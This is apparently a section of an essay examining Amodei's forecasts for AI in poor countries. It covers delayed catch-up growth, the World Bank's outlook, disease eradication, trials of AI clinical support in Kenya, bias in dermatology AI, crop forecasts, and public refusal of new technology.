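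A ten-year delay in AI's boost to growth could leave a poor country much poorer. Suppose income starts at $4,200 a person and grows by 2.5 percent a year without AI and by 18.5 percent with it, compounding continuously. If the boost comes at once, income reaches about $26,700 after ten years. If the boost comes ten years late, income is only about $5,400 by then. The country then grows equally fast in both cases, so it stays about five times as rich with the early start as with the late one. The difference in dollars keeps growing, from about $21,300 after ten years to about $135,600 after twenty.

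Latham-Proença's technical note, *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), gives the final ratio as e^(B × D), where B is the boost to yearly growth, D is the delay in years and e is about 2.718. With B at 0.16 and D at 10, the ratio is 4.95. In his model, the boost builds up over 15 years, which postpones the full gap to year 25 but does not change its size. The table applies his formula to slower growth and other delays.

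| Growth in rich countries with AI | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% (machines do every task) | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 24.5 times |
| 12.1% (machines take over three-quarters of human tasks) | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 7.7% (machines take over half of human tasks) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 4.5% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

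Each cell shows how many times richer the poor country would have been without the delay. The last row matters because the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas consider 4 to 5 percent growth a reasonable forecast for rich countries, and double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely". At that lower rate, a ten-year delay leaves a poor country's income about a fifth lower, which is serious but hardly a new age of inequality. At 18 percent, the same delay would raise the income ratio between the United States and sub-Saharan Africa from today's 37 to 1 to more than 180 to 1, if both otherwise grew equally fast.

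In this model, poor countries eventually grow almost as fast as Amodei hopes, but too late to meet his timeline of 5 to 10 years. Even this forecast may be too optimistic, because Proenca assumes that every country automates as fully as the leaders once its delay is over. Countries did not all industrialize as fully as the leaders after the Industrial Revolution, and Britain's income per person rose from about 5 times Mali's in 1800 to about 25 times today.

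### Buying the machines

Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, argues that poor countries should acquire AI-enhanced machinery, and that their governments should find and remove whatever stops firms from investing in it. He prefers this to buying shares in AI companies or sending workers abroad to earn money for their families.

Tadepalli calls this the most optimistic strategy because a country can import a self-driving tractor but must wait many years for a better school to produce results. East Asian governments once did something similar by making savers accept very low interest so that firms could borrow cheaply and expand.

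Poor countries would have trouble paying for AI and robots. If robots make most of the world's cheap goods, a poor country will struggle to earn dollars from exports. Proenca also expects investors to move their money to the richest countries, where AI makes investment most profitable, raising interest rates elsewhere. Tadepalli fears that this could push heavily indebted governments into default well before AI transforms their economies. According to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026), many of these governments already owe too much to pay for expensive AI projects. Some countries could stay poor because they have too little income to buy the machines that would raise it.

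Even if a country escapes the trap, the new income goes first to whoever owns the machines. Textile factories spread some of their income through wages, but here the government would have to tax the owners and distribute the money. Tadepalli is confident that the United States would redistribute enough, but much less confident that poor countries would. A ruler who needs workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and might lose that reason if machines did the work.

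### Why the World Bank is more hopeful

The World Bank sees AI as a rare chance for poor countries. Its *World Development Report 2026* estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in rich ones, according to IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026). AI could noticeably raise productivity in another 16.2 percent of jobs in poorer countries, close to the 18.7 percent in rich ones. The Bank recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that can advise farmers, nurses and teachers, even over a basic phone.

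These estimates and Proenca's argument can both be right, because they concern different technologies. The Bank studies tools that people already use, which mostly affect office work, and poor countries have little of it. Proenca assumes machines that can do almost any job, including cooking and construction. A chatbot cannot replace a farmer in Malawi, but a robot that sews shirts could keep the farmer's daughter from ever getting a factory job. The 4.5 percent figure covers only jobs that exist today, not those a country might otherwise gain.

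Even with today's tools, rich countries may gain more. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI most benefits industries that depend on knowledge and skilled workers, and concludes that it could widen income gaps in the near future. A lack of basic services is another obstacle. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

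The Bank's strongest evidence for optimism is how quickly AI is spreading. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took 20, but middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. As with mobile phones, though, people can have a tool without producing much more with it. Proenca has a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, often for tips on trading cryptocurrency. In the IMF working paper *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) point out that technology can spread widely without closing the productivity gap. They think catching up depends less on access to AI than on a country's ability to use new knowledge.

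How long cheap labor keeps its value depends largely on robots. Proenca admits that his argument becomes much less important if AI can do office work but machines cannot do most physical work. Poor countries have many young workers, who could then specialize in making physical goods for export. Björkegren adds that very cheap AI could give a small manufacturer the designs and advertising that once required teams of professionals. If capable robots arrive ten years after capable software, a country could use that time to build factories much as South Korea did, with AI doing the engineering.

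## Health, food and climate advances, and people who refuse them

A vaccine protects a child whether or not her parents can find work, so medicine could help people whom the new industries leave out. Amodei is more optimistic about health than about anything else in the section. He thinks "maybe 50%" of AI-driven health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. His suggested goal is for people in the developing world to be substantially healthier by then than people in rich countries are today.

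Amodei does not say what the 50 percent measures. Half of all new drugs could bring most of the benefit or very little, depending on whether that half included a better malaria vaccine. Whatever it measures, the schedule is tight, because he expects scientists to make the discoveries during the same 5 to 10 years. If new treatments appear at a steady rate for ten years and each takes equally long to reach the poorest countries, that delay must be five years or less for half of them to arrive by the end of the decade. If everything has to happen within five years, the delay can be at most two and a half years.

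Doctors in rich countries began using effective HIV drug combinations in 1996, but by 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them. Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection for six months, arrived faster. The United States approved it in June 2025, and it reached Eswatini and Zambia that November, though in small quantities. Amodei's forecast requires a large number of new treatments to arrive at a pace closer to lenacapavir's, but he told Patel in February 2026 that he expects the drug approval process to become backed up even in the United States.

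### What the eradication campaigns show

Amodei bases his optimism partly on past campaigns against disease. Smallpox disappeared in the 1970s, and in 2024 he described polio and guinea worm as nearly eradicated, with fewer than 100 cases a year.

Guinea worm has since come even closer to eradication. The Carter Center's *10 Guinea Worm Cases Reported Last Year, Lowest on Record* reports 10 human cases in 2025, down from 15 in 2024 and about 3.5 million in 1986. Without a vaccine or medicine, the campaign relied on water filters, hundreds of thousands of trained volunteers, and cash rewards for reporting cases. In 2025 national programs investigated more than a million reports, nearly all within 24 hours. But the worm also infects animals, and animal infections rose slightly that year.

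Polio cases, by contrast, have risen since 2021. Wild poliovirus paralyzed 6 people in 2021, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Polio Global update* (2026). The total for 2026 is already at least 53. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October, twice its total for all of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), and Pakistan had reported 11, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026).

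Amodei's figure also leaves out most people paralyzed by polio. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread where few children are immune and regain its ability to cause paralysis. The July 2026 edition of WHO's *Polio Global update* counts 463 cases of paralysis from vaccine-derived virus in 2024 and 245 in 2025.

He expects AI to improve the mathematical models that guide these campaigns. The models estimate how many people each case will infect. If a polio case would infect six people in a population with no immunity, the disease dies out once more than five-sixths of people are immune, because each case then infects fewer than one person on average. A good model can find the districts below that level and predict where the virus will spread next. WHO's African office already uses AI to spot gaps in polio surveillance and weak vaccination campaigns, according to *Polio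 This Week* (2026), the bulletin of the Global Polio Eradication Initiative.

But Afghanistan's main problem is getting vaccine to children whom planners already know about. Zarin TV (2026), a small outlet, reports that experts warn the Taliban deprived many children of vaccine by stopping door-to-door campaigns and moving vaccination to mosques. Afghan officials instead blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. A better model could help planners cope with either problem, but it could not reverse a government's decision.

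Money is a second limit. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and worldwide health aid fell by about a fifth that year. GPEI planned for a 30 percent budget cut in 2026. Amodei writes that he learned as an early donor to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, that some health charities are far more effective than others. He hopes AI can make them more effective still. Better choices and logistics would stretch a smaller budget, but health programs would still need money for vaccines and nurses.

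Amodei said in 2024 that all this would take a "huge effort." In February 2026 he told Patel that he worried less about rich countries, where markets would deliver new drugs, than about poor ones, where markets often don't function. He said Anthropic was working with philanthropists and with groups that deliver medicine in Africa, India and Latin America, and called delivery "the thing I think that won't happen on its own". His 50 percent forecast therefore depends as much on donors and governments as on AI, and many of those donors and governments have cut their spending since he made it.

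### Simpler vaccines and altered mosquitoes

Some inventions would make delivery easier. The two malaria vaccines now in use each require four doses, the last about a year after the third. If 90 percent of children return after each dose, only 73 percent of those who start will receive all four. A single-dose vaccine would prevent that loss, and Amodei notes that researchers are trying to develop one.

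He also suggests changing the mosquitoes. One method uses *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes it harder for mosquitoes to carry viruses such as dengue. Amodei writes that infected mosquitoes would "infect all the other mosquitos," but the bacterium passes from mothers to their young. It spreads because an infected male and an uninfected female produce eggs that do not hatch, while infected females can breed with any male. In a randomized trial in the Indonesian city of Yogyakarta, releasing infected mosquitoes cut dengue by 77 percent. Malaria is spread by different mosquitoes, in which *Wolbachia* is much harder to establish.

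A gene drive is more powerful because nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it, whereas an animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. The drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive across. If a drive starts as 1 percent of the copies of a gene in a population, always copies itself and does its carriers no harm, it makes up about 2 percent in the next generation, 4 percent in the one after, and 99 percent by the ninth. An ordinary gene would stay at about 1 percent. Scientists can use a drive to spread resistance to the malaria parasite or to make females sterile. In a 2018 experiment at Imperial College London, a drive that made females sterile wiped out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes in 7 to 11 generations.

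Amodei likes these methods because they need only "one or a few centralized actions" instead of treatment for millions of people. Nobody has yet released a gene drive in the wild.

### AI in the clinic

Researchers have already tested AI in ordinary clinics in a poor country, though with far weaker models than Amodei has in mind. Penda Health runs private clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool reads the officers' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. If the signal is red, the officer must read a warning before continuing.

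*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Patients did not clearly do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 4.3 percent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the tool used.

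Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomized trial at the same company, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but this could again be chance, since the results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

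The trial could reliably detect only a very large benefit, a halving of failures. Penda's care was already better than usual, so a rural public clinic might gain more. The tool cost 4 cents a patient, and patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

The officers' response to the warnings matters more for Amodei's argument. A panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases and ignored it in 232. A smarter model would give better advice, but officers were already not taking good advice from the trial's model.

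Test scores would have suggested a much bigger effect. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* describes a study in Rwanda in which AI models beat local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and reports similar results from Kenya. Those studies used written cases, whereas a real patient may be unable to afford the medicine or may get better without it.

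AI can also fail because its developers trained it mostly on data from people unlike the patients it is used on. In *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda* (2023), Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues tested an app called Skin Image Search on 123 photographs that Ugandan patients had sent to a telehealth company in 2018. The app lists its five most likely diagnoses, and the correct one was among them for 17 percent of the photographs, compared with the 69.9 percent its developer reported from its own data. Only an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the app's training images showed black skin.

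Fungal infections were the largest group, and the app got none of the 33 right. Without them, its score rises only to 21 out of 90, or 23 percent, so unfamiliar diseases cannot explain the whole gap. This was an early version, and the "correct" answers came from general practitioners, not skin specialists. The underlying problem has persisted, though. A later review, *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, finds that developers still train such models largely on lighter skin.

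### A second Green Revolution

During the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, plant breeders produced short varieties of wheat and rice whose stems could hold up heavy heads of grain. With fertilizer and irrigation, these varieties greatly increased harvests in Asia. Africa gained less, partly because it had little irrigation and many of its farmers grew other crops. Amodei hopes AI can bring about a second Green Revolution through better crop genetics and more efficient supply chains.

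Some of the help may be simpler than a new seed, such as a weather forecast. An Indian farmer who sows after the first showers can lose the crop if the rains then stop. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead, and the forecasts correctly predicted a long pause in the rains. An earlier randomized trial in the state of Telangana, using forecasts made without AI, suggests that farmers act on this information. Those who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on their crops.

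Forecasts help farmers avoid losses but won't multiply harvests as the wheat of the first Green Revolution did. Farmers also need money and buyers. The blog Under Development cites a review of farm advice programs, which often taught farmers something but raised yields and profits inconsistently, frequently because farmers could not borrow to buy supplies or had nowhere to sell a surplus. The blog adds that inequality between farms and between regions rose after the first Green Revolution, even though the seeds were in principle available to everyone.

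### Cheaper ways to limit warming

Amodei expects climate change to hurt poor countries most. He hopes that AI will improve clean energy, carbon removal, and lab-grown meat, so that limiting warming costs much less. Poor countries could then put more of their effort into growth. If a solar plant costs less than a coal plant, a government doesn't have to choose between growth and lower emissions. This change can happen quickly. In 2024, households and firms in Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, mostly because the panels were cheap and grid power was expensive.

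The passage covers slowing or preventing climate change but not adapting to the warming already under way. Adaptation matters more to a country like Malawi, which emits so little that its own cuts would barely affect the climate. Its farmers will face hotter and less predictable seasons regardless of new technology, and they need hardier crops, flood defenses and warnings of bad weather. AI could help with all of these, as the monsoon forecasts show, so discussing adaptation would have strengthened Amodei's case.

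### The opt-out problem

All these benefits depend on people accepting them, and Amodei worries that some will refuse, as opponents of vaccines do now. If the people least able to make good decisions reject the technology that would improve their decisions, they could fall further behind and become even less likely to accept it. He fears that this cycle could create a "dystopian underclass."

Amodei does not think it is ethical to coerce people, and would rather improve their understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He finds it encouraging that movements against technology have historically been "more bark than bite," because most individuals end up adopting useful products. The technologies that opponents have held back, such as nuclear power, tend to need a collective decision.

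Genetically modified crops fit this pattern. In 2010 India's government blocked an eggplant modified to resist insects, but Bangladesh approved a similar one in 2013, and thousands of its farmers now grow it. Farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat planted modified cotton illegally before the government approved any, and most Indian cotton is now modified. In 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit for Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a hunger crisis in 2002.

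This pattern is a problem for some of Amodei's own hopes, such as gene drives. A villager can decline a vaccine but not a gene drive spreading through the local mosquitoes, which may also cross into the next country, so somebody has to decide for everyone. Gene drives avoid the need for millions of individual treatments, but they require the sort of decision that he says gets blocked. If a government went ahead over its people's objections, it would also come close to the coercion he rejects.

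In August 2025, Burkina Faso's military government shut down Target Malaria, a research project working toward gene drives. The shutdown came days after the project released genetically modified male mosquitoes, even though those mosquitoes carried no gene drive. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children, so a long delay could mean many more deaths. But it is reasonable to be careful with a gene drive, which may be impossible to recall once released, and understanding the science better would not settle who should have the right to release one.

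Individual refusal can matter too. A phone company can get rich if "most people" become customers, but polio can keep spreading if a fifth of the population is not immune. People also refuse for reasons other than misunderstanding science. In 2011 the CIA used a fake vaccination campaign in Pakistan in its search for Osama bin Laden, so some parents' later suspicion of vaccinators had a basis in fact. An AI that explained immunology to these parents would not be addressing their objection.

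So far, people in poorer countries seem keener on AI than people in rich ones. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 percent of people in emerging economies said they trusted AI, compared with 39 percent in advanced economies. The same year, the Pew Research Center found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about a fifth of Indians. Surveys like these can miss the poorest people, especially those who are offline. Despite this apparent enthusiasm, poor countries are not catching up in AI use, which depends on more than attitudes.

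People in poorer countries use AI much less because many of them cannot get it. Under Development cites Anthropic figures that imply the average person in Singapore uses Claude about 23 times as much as the average Nigerian. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. About 60 percent of the region's people live within range of mobile internet but do not use it, probably more because of price than by choice. For the poorest fifth, the cheapest device that can go online costs about 99 percent of a month's income.

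Amodei described a different underclass in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He writes that AI seems to be advancing "from the bottom of the ability ladder to the top," taking over the work of less able people first. Someone who loses one job to AI can retrain, but someone whom AI outperforms at nearly everything may have no job to retrain for. He fears that such people could form an "unemployed or very-low-wage 'underclass.'"

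In "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024), people fall behind because they refuse AI, and Amodei hopes to persuade them. His 2026 essay describes workers who fall behind because employers adopt AI, whatever the workers think of it. A laid-off clerk in Manila who used and trusted AI would still need an income.
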